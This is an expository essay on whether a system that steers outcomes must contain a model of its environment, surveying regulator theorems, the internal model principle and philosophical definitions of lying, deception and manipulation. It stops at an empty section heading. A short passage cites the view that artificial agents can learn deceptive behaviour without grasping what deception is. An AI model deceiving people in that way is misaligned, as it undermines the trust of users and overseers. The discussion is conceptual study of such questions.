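# Whether an optimizer must represent what it acts on, and whether deceiving requires a concept of lying

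## What it means to represent, to model and to label

Researchers in control engineering, philosophy of mind, animal behaviour and machine learning have asked how much a system must know about its surroundings to change them. Two linked questions are whether a system that reliably steers outcomes must contain a model of the causes it works through, and whether a system can deceive or manipulate others without classifying its own acts as deceptive. Part of the disagreement is about words. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

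A room thermostat is a simple case of steering. The old mechanical kind contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the air warms or cools. When the room is cold, the strip touches an electrical contact and the boiler runs. As the room warms, the strip curls away from the contact and the boiler stops. This mechanism alone keeps a room near 20 degrees all winter.

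As an example of deceiving, suppose a car salesman wants to hide a worn gearbox. He has found that buyers ask fewer questions about the rest of the car when he tells them, truthfully, that the engine was serviced last month. They buy the car believing that all of it is sound. It is not obvious how much of this he has to understand for the remark to work. He may think carefully about what each buyer believes, or he may just have learned that the remark sells cars.

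### What an optimizer is

An optimizer is a system that reliably moves its surroundings, or itself, into a small set of target states from many starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. A thermostat is an optimizer because it brings a room to about 20 degrees whether the room starts at 12 or 16, even if someone opens a window for ten minutes. A computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess is also an optimizer, because it arrives at the same answer even if someone replaces the guess with a nearby number while it runs. Billiard balls after a break are not an optimizer, since a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap is not one either, because it keeps water in a bottle but does nothing to bring back water that has spilled.

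The definition of "optimizer" leaves out what goes on inside the system. If it required a system to predict the results of its actions and pick the best, every optimizer would have a model by definition.

This neutrality means that a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl also counts as an optimizer. *Defining optimization* raises the general objection that most attempted definitions include any system that settles into a resting state, whereas people care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. It also considers the more radical worry that any outcome could be called what the system was "optimizing" for, but does not find it serious. Requiring many starting points deals with most of that worry, because a single history does not show where the system would have gone from elsewhere. The marble still counts as an optimizer, but it copes with very few disturbances.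 It recovers from a shove but cannot cross a ridge in the bowl, whereas a robot with the job of getting the marble to the bottom would lift it over. The marble's lack of a model therefore does almost nothing to settle whether optimizers in general need one. That question becomes hard when the disturbances are varied or there are many goals.

Two more terms belong here. A regulator is an optimizer whose task is to keep some quantity within bounds or as predictable as possible; the thermostat is one, and a famous theorem from 1970 is often cited for the claim that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed, and its goal if it has one, to its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

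a_t ~ π(· | h_t, g),

where h_t is the history of observations and earlier actions up to time t, g is the task, and π gives a probability for each possible action a_t. The thermostat's policy fits in a line: below the set temperature, run the boiler; above it, stop.

### Encoded in behaviour, internal variable, label

An engineer with only a log of when the boiler ran could estimate how cold the nights were, because the boiler runs longer when it is colder outside. The outdoor temperature is then *encoded in behaviour*, meaning that an observer can work it out just from what the system does. But no part of the thermostat stands for the outdoor temperature, because the strip responds only to the indoor air around it.

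The curve of the thermostat's strip varies with the room's temperature, and the boiler depends on that curve, so bending the strip with a finger can switch the boiler on or off. This makes the curve an *internal variable*, a state inside the system that varies with some fact and that the system's choices depend on.

The thermostat entirely lacks a *label*, which is a category that a system uses to class its own acts across different situations. It runs the boiler both when the room is occupied and when the house is empty with the door open, but it has no category of waste that would group heating the empty house with leaving a tap on.

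A driver who brakes for a pedestrian can have a reaction time, a perception of where the pedestrian is, and a label for what she did. Anyone with a recording of the car's movements could work out her reaction time, though she need not have a figure for it in her head. Her perception is an internal variable that causes the braking, so she would brake in the same way for a cardboard figure that she mistook for a pedestrian. She may also class what she did as giving way, along with letting a bus pull out or holding a door. That label probably played no part in the braking, and somebody who had never formed the category would have stopped just as quickly. She uses the label when she applies a rule about giving way to a situation she has not met before.

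Good performance is weak evidence that a system has a particular internal variable. Li and colleagues describe a program that perfectly predicts the next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They find it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, so they define a world model by what is inside the network.

Their definition runs as follows. Some world W produces the network's input through an observation function α, such as a camera. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into internal activity, and the second part turns that activity into output. The activity contains a model M of the world if there is a simple function g that reads M off the activity, and a simple description φ of the world that yields the same thing:

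φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for each state w of the world.

In their illustration, W is a living room, α is the camera on a robot vacuum cleaner, and M is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The requirement that the reading function g be simple is important, because without it g could do all the computing itself and any network would seem to contain almost anything. For the same reason, they call a model learned only if no equally simple function could have read M straight from the input.

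Li and colleagues' definition covers the state of the world, and they expressly leave the effects of actions for later work. An optimizer may need more than this to steer its environment. The kind of world model that matters for an optimizer is information sufficient to predict how the environment changes under each available action.

### What philosophers ask of a representation

Many philosophers require more than an internal variable before they call something a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, doubt that even they could agree on one definition. They sort the existing uses of the word by what each requires. In the most permissive use, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so heart rate represents excitement. A stricter use also requires that the information be relevant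 to the system's goals, or be in a form that the rest of the system could use. The signal from the retina, for instance, contains enough information to identify an object, but only after much further processing. The strictest use requires that the state actually have an effect. Neuroscientists say that an area of a monkey's visual cortex represents motion partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving.

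Baker and colleagues point to experimental evidence that some of the information a researcher can decode from a brain has no effect on what the brain does. The same caution applies to a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the fact can be read from the activity, but to show that the network uses it, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the output changes.

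Behaviour can sometimes help narrow down what an animal represents without any such surgery. Frogs reportedly snap at cardboard cutouts that share only the rough shape and movement of a worm, which suggests that their prey-catching relies on shape and movement and ignores other features. Researchers found the part of the frog's brain responsible decades ago but still dispute exactly what its activity represents.

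It must also be possible for a representation to be wrong, which correlation alone does not allow. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of a cup, even though, as Baker and colleagues observe, her visual system carries as much information about the cup as anyone else's. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) uses the example of seeing a rope and thinking of a snake. If the inner state meant only "snake or rope", it would not be mistaken, so to call it an error we have to say what the state is for.

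Accounts of representation differ on whether error must be possible. The philosopher Harding (2023), writing on language-processing systems, requires information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets similar conditions on information and use but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

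A lit match held under the thermostat's strip will stop the boiler even in a freezing room. The strip has misrepresented the room's temperature if its job is to track that, but it has made no error if its job is to track only its own temperature. Whether something counts as an internal variable, as defined above, does not depend on what its job is. Proving that some optimizer must contain an internal variable therefore falls well short of proving that it has beliefs. But if an optimizer works without an internal variable for some fact, it also works without representing that fact in any fuller sense.

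### Predicting and knowing causes

A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but forcing the needle down does not bring rain, because a drop in air pressure causes both the low reading and the rain. Statisticians distinguish P(rain | needle low), the chance of rain when one observes a low needle, from P(rain | do(needle low)), the chance of rain when somebody sets it low. The first is high, while the second is the ordinary chance of rain. A person could forecast well from the barometer for years and still be mistaken about what would happen if she moved the needle.

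Records from a house with a thermostat can mislead in the same way. Over a year, the boiler runs hardest on the coldest days, so a program trained only to continue the records would learn that a running boiler goes with cold weather. Its forecasts would be fine, but anyone who took the pattern to mean that the boiler causes the cold would wrongly expect switching it off to warm the air outside. Zhu makes a corresponding distinction between passive models, which learn regularities from observation, and models that predict how the environment responds to actions.

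A causal model covers still more than a world model. It represents what would change if something outside the system altered part of the environment, including in ways the system itself never could. A world model for the thermostat would represent that the room warms when the boiler is on and cools when it is off. A causal model of the house would also cover the effects of new insulation in the loft, or of the match under the strip.

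When a policy has learned to act well without a separate model of its environment, people often say that it contains one implicitly. Zhu writes that effective decision-making often requires "implicitly capturing" relevant aspects of the environment. This could mean that an observer can reconstruct the environment from the policy's choices, which would not show how the policy makes them. It could also mean that the policy computes its choices from an internal state that tracks the environment.

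### Lying, deception and manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from a dictionary definition of lying, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive". Most philosophers instead require that the speaker believe the statement is false, whether or not it is. On the traditional account, a person lies if she tells someone something she believes is false, intending that person to believe it. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional account he lied, although his statement was true and he misled nobody about the hiding place.

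Philosophers dispute whether lying requires an intention to deceive, as the traditional definition says. A student tells the dean she did not plagiarize, when both know that she did and each knows that the other knows. She cannot expect the dean to believe her. Several philosophers still call this a lie, and Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe. Their critics answer that a statement everyone knows to be false is not really an assertion. *Lying and Deception* considers the fallback position that the traditional definition might still describe the kind of lie that mainly interests philosophers.

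Deception has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Deception also doesn't require a statement, since someone can deceive a thief by packing a suitcase so that the thief thinks the house is about to be empty. A true statement can deceive too. Philosophers call it paltering when someone uses a true remark to mislead on purpose, and the salesman is paltering if he means his line about the engine to mislead.

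Writers disagree about whether deception requires intention. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", includes accidents. By this definition, a woman who announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, deceives a man who thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers reject that result. They define deceiving as intentionally causing a belief that one knows or believes to be false, and use "mislead" for the wider class. The broader notion of deception is common outside philosophy. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, Heather Roff quotes Bond and Robinson's definition, "false communication to the benefit of the communicator", which doesn't mention intention, alongside Whaley's, which includes an intent to manipulate.

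Deception here means causing a false belief in another, intentionally or not, to one's own advantage. Requiring an advantage excludes kind deceptions, such as when Roff's imaginary robot butler tells its owner that he looks very nice.

Manipulation is the least settled of the three notions. Roughly, it means influencing another's beliefs or choices in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. Each kind has trouble with familiar cases. Trickery theories, for example, have trouble with a teenager who persistently nags for a phone, because the teenager hides nothing and says nothing false, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative.

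Most of these theories of manipulation require intention, and some require more. Claudia Mills holds that the manipulator offers bad reasons as good ones while knowing them to be bad. Michael Klenk requires much less. He considers manipulation a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator does not care whether the method shows the target any real reasons. Shlomo Cohen treats intention as one typical feature among several, with no fixed set of them necessary. A system that steered people's choices with no grasp of good and bad reasons would not count as manipulative on Mills's account, but might well on Klenk's, if a machine can be negligent at all.

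The strict definitions do not settle the question about labels, because they do not imply that whoever deceives intentionally must know that he is deceiving. The traditional definition of lying requires a belief about the statement and an intention about the hearer's belief. It does not require the speaker to have the concept of a lie, or to put this statement in the same class as others he has made. A small child who says "I didn't eat it", believes that she did, and wants her father to think otherwise meets every condition, even if she has not yet learned to class some of her remarks as lies.

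### Four things a deceiver might track

The salesman's success could rest on much or little knowledge, and it helps to take the possible items one at a time.

The salesman might track how the buyer will respond. He repeats the line about the engine because it leads to fewer questions and more sales. He then acts on buyers much as the thermostat acts on the boiler. Roff argues that intent requires a theory of mind, an understanding that others have beliefs and wishes, but also that artificial agents can learn deceptive behaviour with no real comprehension of what deception is. Her first claim seems too strong for this salesman, since he can intend that the buyer sign without having any view about what the buyer thinks.

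The seller might also track what the buyer believes. If he knows the buyer thinks the gearbox is sound, he can foresee that a friend's warning would undo the sale, and prepare for it. A seller who knows only that his sales line works would have to learn from experience that it fails when a mechanic comes along.

Tracking whether a message is true is separate from tracking what the hearer believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Michael, who has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. Some philosophers say that Michael deceived her, and they widen their definitions to include him, although he attended only to what she believed and not to whether it was true. In a palter, the words are true, so the relevant message is what the hearer takes from them. A salesman who tracks truth knows both that the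 engine was serviced, as he says, and that the gearbox is worn.

Finally, he might recognize that what he is doing counts as lying or deceiving. Two salesmen with the same knowledge of the gearbox could use the same line on the same buyer, one thinking "I'm deceiving her" and the other "that's just selling". The difference might not show in that sale, but it could show later if both resolved to be honest and only one saw that the resolution applied to the line about the engine.

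The hearer's response, the hearer's belief and the truth of the message are facts about what the deceiver acts on or talks about, so the question of whether an optimizer needs a model applies to each. We can ask whether each fact is merely encoded in the deceiver's behaviour or is an internal variable. The question of whether deceiving requires a concept of lying concerns only the fact that the act counts as lying, which is a fact about the deceiver's own conduct.

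## Theorems about regulators: when good control implies a model

Engineers often begin designing a control system by modeling what they want to control. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that such a model is necessary. They were also interested in the brain. If regulation requires a model, then a brain that keeps its owner alive must contain models of its surroundings, and neurophysiologists would know what to look for. Later writers found that the proof supports a much weaker claim than the one in the title, and several of them proved other theorems in the hope of getting closer to the title's claim.

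### The theorem of 1970

Conant and Ashby consider a system in state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that S and R determine. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. S covers the bird's flight and the gun's behaviour, R is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. The state varies at random. The regulator is a rule p(R | S) that gives the probability of each action in each state.

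The obvious test of a regulator is whether it keeps the outcome within some set of good outcomes. Conant and Ashby discuss that test but use another in the proof. They count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes z. It is zero when one outcome is certain and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely. It does not depend on which outcome is the likely one, so a hunter who always misses scores as well as one who always hits.

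The main step in the proof is a lemma that under an optimal regulator, each state leads to exactly one outcome. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. One of these outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. If the regulator always took the action leading to that outcome in this state, the outcome probabilities would become more unequal and the entropy would fall, so the original regulator was not optimal.

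An optimal regulator might still pick at random among several actions that all lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as needless complexity, so they keep one action for each state and discard the others. The action is then a fixed function of the state, R = h(S), which is all they mean by calling the regulator a model. They admit that an optimal regulator with needless randomness is not a model in this sense.

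It helps to try the theorem on a small case. Say the system has four equally likely states, numbered 0 to 3, and the regulator has four actions, also numbered 0 to 3. The outcome is

Z = (state + action) mod 2,

which is 0 when the sum is even and 1 when it is odd. A regulator that responds to even states with action 0 and to odd states with action 1 always brings about outcome 0, so the entropy is zero. To do this it only has to distinguish odd states from even ones.

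If the regulator tossed a coin between actions 0 and 1 whenever the state was 0, outcome 1 would occur one time in eight and the entropy would rise to 0.54 bits. The lemma rules this out. A coin toss between actions 0 and 2 would not raise the entropy, because both are even. Conant and Ashby remove this kind of randomness in the last step.

Each state has two suitable actions, so 2⁴ = 16 functions survive that step, all of which keep the outcome at 0. One responds to each state with the action of the same number, so an observer who saw only the action could work out the exact state. Another uses only actions 0 and 1, so the observer could learn only whether the state was odd or even. Under the theorem, both regulators are equally good models of the system.

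A regulator that never varies can also count as a model, because a constant is a function of the state. Suppose the outcome is the action mod 2, whatever the state. Always taking action 0 is then optimal. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives the example of a golfer on a green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball goes in whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator there. Its angle is a function of the hole's position, but it obviously doesn't model that position.

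### Objections to the theorem

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the original paper has "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He objects partly to the word "model". Building a model usually means reconstructing a system's hidden variables from limited information. The theorem's "model" is a function of the system's state, which need not reconstruct anything, so a device that copies its input to its output would qualify.

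The theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the full state. Conant and Ashby begin with a regulator that gets information about disturbances by some route, but their proof deals with rules of the form p(R | S), in which the state is the input. This removes the problem a model would normally solve, which is working out the parts of the state that the regulator can't observe. An air-traffic controller, for example, needs a picture of where the aircraft are because she cannot see them all.

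The word "every" in the title is also wrong, because the theorem covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point this out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, and credit blog posts by John Baez in 2016 and by Wentworth with noticing it earlier. Thobani adds that a regulator without randomness is "simplest" only in an information-theoretic sense. A noise-free device may take an engineer more work to build than a noisy one.

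Conant and Ashby consider various things that people call models, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, and find no natural boundary between models and everything else. They concede that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true, including the one in their title. They think their own definition marks out a case worth stating, but they also conclude that the theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory" and founds a theoretical neurology. Those conclusions need a much richer definition of a model than the one they use.

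Others have drawn similar conclusions since. Thobani cites psychologists who take the theorem to prove that the brain must build models to simulate possible futures, and a roboticist who tells new graduate students it shows that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) recasts the theorem as a guide to how learning systems might use a compressed world model, and relies on one-to-one mappings between regulator and system. The 1970 proof does not supply such mappings. For example, the odd-or-even regulator responds to states 0 and 2 with the same action.

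### Regulators with partial information

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. First, the regulator receives an observation X instead of the state S. If X contains enough information to reconstruct S exactly, the old proof still works, and the action is a function of S even though S is not the input. This result is less trivial than the original, because two radar pictures of aircraft in the same positions must produce the same response, however different the pictures look.

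Usually the observation leaves some doubt about the state, and the relevant quantity is then the *posterior*, P(S | X), the probability of each state given the observation. Wentworth also replaces low entropy with the more familiar goal of maximizing expected utility, which is the average value of the result on some scale. Suppose a dark sky and a falling barometer each make rain 70 per cent likely, and nothing else about them bears on the decision. The same actions are then best in both cases, so a regulator with no needless variation will respond to both in the same way, which makes its action a function of the posterior.

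Wentworth was unsure whether this also holds when the goal is low entropy. With expected utility, one can find the best action for each observation separately, but entropy can't be broken down that way. Suppose a regulator makes outcome 0 certain after one observation and outcome 1 certain after another. The outcome has zero entropy given either observation, but if the two observations are equally likely, its overall entropy is one bit.

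Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves that the result does carry over, even when chance affects the outcome as well. Hold fixed how the regulator responds to every observation but one. After that one, it takes action r₁ with probability q and action r₂ otherwise. The overall distribution of outcomes is then the mixture qA + (1 − q)B, where A is the distribution if the regulator always takes r₁ after that observation, and B the distribution if it always takes r₂. Entropy is concave, which means that

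H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B).

Randomising can therefore never beat the better of the two actions, and it is strictly worse unless A and B are the same. An optimal regulator without needless randomness must always take the same action after the same observation. A similar argument shows that it takes different actions after two observations only if they lead to different posteriors. Harwood's proof also drops Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. (They do not in the small case above, where the outcome can be always 0 or always 1.)

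Harwood stresses that all the results so far are about behaviour. They constrain which action goes with which observation, but not the internal structure that produces the pairing. A lookup table like the one for tic-tac-toe would satisfy them.

A reader who commented on Harwood's post doubted that the theorem applies to anything practical. A room thermostat responds repeatedly to the temperature it controls, whereas the theorem's regulator acts once and gets no feedback on the result. Harwood replied that the set-up is a toy model, and that low entropy is often necessary for achieving a goal, but not sufficient. Conant and Ashby did claim to cover devices that correct errors after the fact, though they thought such devices primitive. In their example, a cow's brain makes its body produce more heat if its blood cools, but ordinarily nerves in the skin detect cold air first, and the body produces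 more heat before the blood temperature falls.

### When a memory must hold the odds

Wentworth's last version goes further and reaches a conclusion about the inside of the regulator. Information now arrives in two rounds. In the first round the regulator receives X and stores something about it in a memory M. In the second it receives Y, which determines the task it faces, and it must act on M and Y alone. Wentworth requires four things:

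- The regulator acts optimally, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
- Information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to retain something from X until it acts.
- Memory is costly, so the regulator retains as little as it can while still acting optimally.
- The later tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task calls for different actions.

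Given these conditions, M is equivalent to the posterior over the state, meaning that two observations leave the same memory exactly when they lead to the same posterior. If two observations lead to different posteriors, some task requires different actions, and the regulator can only act differently if its memory differs. If they lead to the same posterior, the same strategy is best for both, so a memory that distinguished them would store useless information.

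The condition about varied tasks is easiest to see with bets. A woman reads a report on a racehorse in the morning and bets in the afternoon, when all she has left is a note she wrote to herself. The report might put the horse's chance of winning at 0.6 or at 0.7. If the bookmaker only ever offers even odds, she should back the horse in either case, so she can write "back it" for both posteriors.

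Now suppose that on some afternoons the bookmaker sells a ticket for 65 pounds that pays 100 pounds if the horse wins. At a chance of 0.7 the ticket is worth 70 pounds on average, so she gains 5 on average by buying it. At 0.6 it is worth 60, and she loses 5. Her note therefore has to distinguish the two cases. If any price might come up, the note has to specify the probability exactly, in any code she likes, but she still has no reason to record the horse's colour.

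The woman's notes must preserve the posterior because she has to perform optimally on a variety of tasks. The limit on memory only removes surplus information. With unlimited paper, she could keep the whole report, and her notes would still differ whenever the posteriors differed. Optimality and variety are both demanding conditions. If the bookmaker sets prices in whole pounds, she has no reason to distinguish 0.701 from 0.702, and if she only needs to bet well, she could get by with "fairly likely".

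The posterior is also less than a world model, because it describes the state of the system and covers the effects of actions only if the unknown state includes facts about how the actions work. Even so, this is the first of these results that puts a model inside the regulator. Later theorems about agents with many goals also use the idea that varied tasks force a system to hold more information.

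### The internal model principle

Control engineers have their own theorem of this kind, which goes back to work by Francis and Wonham in 1976. A car's cruise control might add ten units of throttle for every kilometre per hour the car is below its target speed. On a long, steady hill that takes five extra units, the car will settle half a kilometre per hour below the target. It can't hold the target speed, because at that speed the controller would add no throttle.

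An engineer can fix this with an *integrator*, which keeps a running total of past errors and adds throttle in proportion to that total. The total grows while the car is too slow. Once the speed is right, the integrator supplies the five units even though the current error is zero, and the total stays constant as long as the slope does.

The *internal model principle* generalises this. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarises the classical version, which covers linear systems. A controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances if it is to cancel a whole class of them perfectly, and keep doing so when the controlled system differs slightly from its design. For constant disturbances the copy is an integrator, and for a regular oscillation it is an oscillator of the same frequency. A heating controller that perfectly cancelled a smooth daily swing in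 temperature would need something inside it with a 24-hour rhythm. The copy is needed because the error is zero when regulation is perfect, so the error signal contains no information about the disturbance, yet the controller must keep producing exactly the right response to it.

The principle does not apply to a simple on/off thermostat, which works without an integrator. As Ruffini notes, this kind of thermostat lets the temperature cycle around the chosen value and never holds it there exactly.

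More abstract versions drop the restriction to linear systems. They divide the world into an outside process that causes disturbances, a *plant* to be controlled, and the controller. The version by Wonham that Thobani examines makes four assumptions. First, the states of the plant and controller are functions of the state of the outside process. Second, regulation eventually becomes perfect. Third, under perfect regulation, the full sequence of controller states is enough in principle to determine the initial state of the outside process. Fourth, once regulation is perfect, the controller runs by itself, with each of its states determining the next. It follows that different states of the outside process always correspond to different states of the controller, so the controller's changes mirror those outside.

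Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, give a precise definition of this mirroring. Say that f takes each state of some system to the next state, and g does the same for the supposed model. The second system models the first if there is a map μ from the states of the first onto those of the second such that

μ(f(x)) = g(μ(x)) for every state x.

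If a model state matches the system's current state, moving both forward one step gives states that also match.

It is unclear how much the theorem adds to its assumptions. A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of the result, objected that the theorem seems to assume its own conclusion. The reply was that this is about right, and that the interesting claim is that the assumptions hold naturally whenever a controller is doing its job. Baltieri and colleagues find one of the standard assumptions hard to motivate.

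Thobani argues that even the conclusion is too weak to justify the word "model". When a bicycle with a suspension spring rides over bumps that shrink steadily until the ground is level, the height of the ground determines how far the spring compresses. Each height produces a different spring length, so the length corresponds exactly to the height. All four assumptions hold, but nobody could use the spring to simulate the ground ahead, because it carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it.

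One could respond by requiring that the outside process stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach; if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is. It also emits radiation in a reliable sequence, which serves as a clock. The rock's position shows whether the first wave was high or low, and the clock shows how many waves have come since. One can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups. The first contains "on the beach after an even number of waves" and "on the seabed after an odd number", and the second contains the other two combinations. The rock switches groups with each wave, so it models the sea by the principle's criteria, even though the waves no longer affect it.

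Thobani argues that a correspondence doesn't make something a model unless something uses it. A real model makes predictions that a controller can use to succeed at its task. Nothing uses the rock's two groups of states, and a person could pick them out only if the states in each group had something else in common or she had an endless list of them. The spring's length, however, affects how the bicycle moves, so it is an internal variable much like the bent strip in a thermostat. It still isn't a model, because it cannot change before the ground does or keep changing without it.

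Baltieri and colleagues compare these internal models with the ones cognitive scientists describe, in which a brain holds beliefs and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. They show that wherever the principle implies a model, an observer can also describe the controller as doing a kind of Bayesian updating, with sets of possibilities in place of probabilities. This updating is very limited, because the beliefs attributed to the controller change in step with the outside process but never depend on what it observes. A navigator who tracked a ship's position using only a clock and a known course would be reasoning in the same way. Baltieri and colleagues therefore treat the Bayesian notion of a model as the more general one.

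### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Virgo and colleagues use the Bayesian notion to prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator. They wanted to account for the many simple devices, such as Braitenberg's vehicles, that manage tasks with apparently no model. Each state x of their agent fixes an action, and each sensor reading moves the agent to a new state. The agent's action changes the state y of the environment and leads to the next reading. An observer decides which combinations (x, y) count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set V of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

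The observer can then read beliefs off V. To each state x of the agent she assigns the belief that the environment is in one of the states

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in V}.

The theorem states that these beliefs always change as they should. If someone held the belief ψ(x), took the agent's action and saw the agent's sensor reading, the belief assigned to the agent's next state would include everything she then considered possible.

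A simplified thermostat shows how this works. The room warms by one degree per step with the boiler on and cools by one degree with it off. The thermostat turns the boiler on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leaves it as it is at 20. The system settles into a cycle of four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20. The observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. A person who believed the room was at 19 or 20 and ran the boiler for a step would expect 20 or 21. If she then read 21, she would know it was 21, which fits the belief assigned to "off". If she read 20, she would know it was exactly 20, but the thermostat would stay "on", to which the observer assigns the vaguer belief "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow for this difference by letting an agent forget.

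The theorem does not require a regulator to observe its whole environment or mirror it perfectly. It also applies to an organism that regulates only its own body temperature, which an observer can interpret as having beliefs about its surroundings. But these beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop does its job with only one state. The observer can assign it the belief that the door is somewhere in the permitted set of positions, and that belief never changes, whatever happens to the door. At the other extreme, a detective eliminates suspects one by one, and Virgo and colleagues expect the beliefs assigned to her to match what she knows. They think many systems of interest lie in between.

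They emphasise that the observer chooses where the agent ends and what its goal is, and that another observer could choose differently. But the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that a designer has to begin by building a model. Their theorem holds for both doorstops and detectives, so good regulation is no evidence of which one a system resembles. To tell, one has to find out how much the system's internal state varies with the environment.

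### Information shared with the world

Ruffini's own theorem uses yet another notion of a model. It treats the world W and the regulator R as two computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed time, with no randomness in either. K(x) stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, so it is small for a regular sequence and large for an irregular one. The regulator contains a model of the world, on this definition, if describing the two programs together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. The saving is their *mutual information*:

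M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R).

A regulator is good if the world's output is simpler with it than without it. Ruffini writes Δ for the difference in complexity. Suppose the record of a room's temperature takes 1,000 bits to describe with the heating off and 100 bits with a thermostat in charge, so that Δ is 900. Before seeing any data, Ruffini gives every program a probability that halves with each extra bit of length. The theorem then limits how probable any particular pair of world and regulator can be, given the output x that someone has observed:

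P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^(−Δ),

where C is a constant. Each bit by which the mutual information falls short of Δ halves the limit. A shortfall of 20 bits lowers it by a factor of about a million. Ruffini concludes that the better a regulator works, the less likely it is to share little information with the world.

That conclusion is hard to accept, because a regulator cannot share more information than it contains. M(W:R) can never be much greater than K(R), the length of the regulator's own program. A thermostat's program is short and stays the same all winter. The unheated room's record gets longer and more irregular with the weather, so Δ can grow far beyond the information the thermostat could share. Ruffini also gives a sharper limit with a further factor of 2^(−K(R)), which takes away at least as much as the mutual information adds. This limit favours a regulator that is easy to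 describe once one knows the world. If a machine makes an irregular noise until someone presses a button, a brick on the button is an excellent regulator by this measure, though it shares almost no information with the machine.

No program can compute K(x) in general, so Ruffini suggests estimating it with ordinary compression software. Ruffini also argues that a good regulator acts as if it were minimising the complexity of the output, but adds that it need not contain a planner or explicitly solve that minimisation problem.

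### What each theorem establishes about a regulator

An engineer could build the odd-or-even regulator in two ways. The first design wires each of the four states directly to an action. The second uses a circuit that computes whether the state is odd and passes the result to a switch. Only the second has a separate internal variable for oddness, which an engineer could flip to change the action. The two machines behave identically, so no theorem about behaviour alone can distinguish them. To reach a conclusion about internal variables, a theorem must assume something about how the regulator works, such as a gap between receiving information and using it.

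| Result | Main conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Full sight of the state, lowest entropy, no needless randomness | The action is a function of the state. Behaviour may encode the whole state, part of it or nothing. |
| Wentworth, one round; Harwood | Partial information, optimal action, no needless variation | Behaviour encodes nothing about the observation beyond the posterior, and perhaps less. |
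| Wentworth, two rounds | Optimal action, delay, costly memory, varied later tasks | An internal variable is equivalent to the posterior. |
| Internal model principle, linear version | Perfect regulation that survives small changes in the plant | Internal variables reproduce the process behind the disturbances. |
| Internal model principle, abstract version | Perfect regulation by a controller that then runs by itself, and whose states reveal how the outside process began | Controller states mirror the outside process, but need not do any work. |
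| Virgo and colleagues | Some set of good conditions that the system never leaves | An observer can assign consistent beliefs to internal states. The beliefs may never change. |
| Ruffini | Deterministic programs, shorter ones more probable | A limit on the probability of each pair of world and regulator. No internal variable follows. |

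## Theorems about agents with many goals or changing environments

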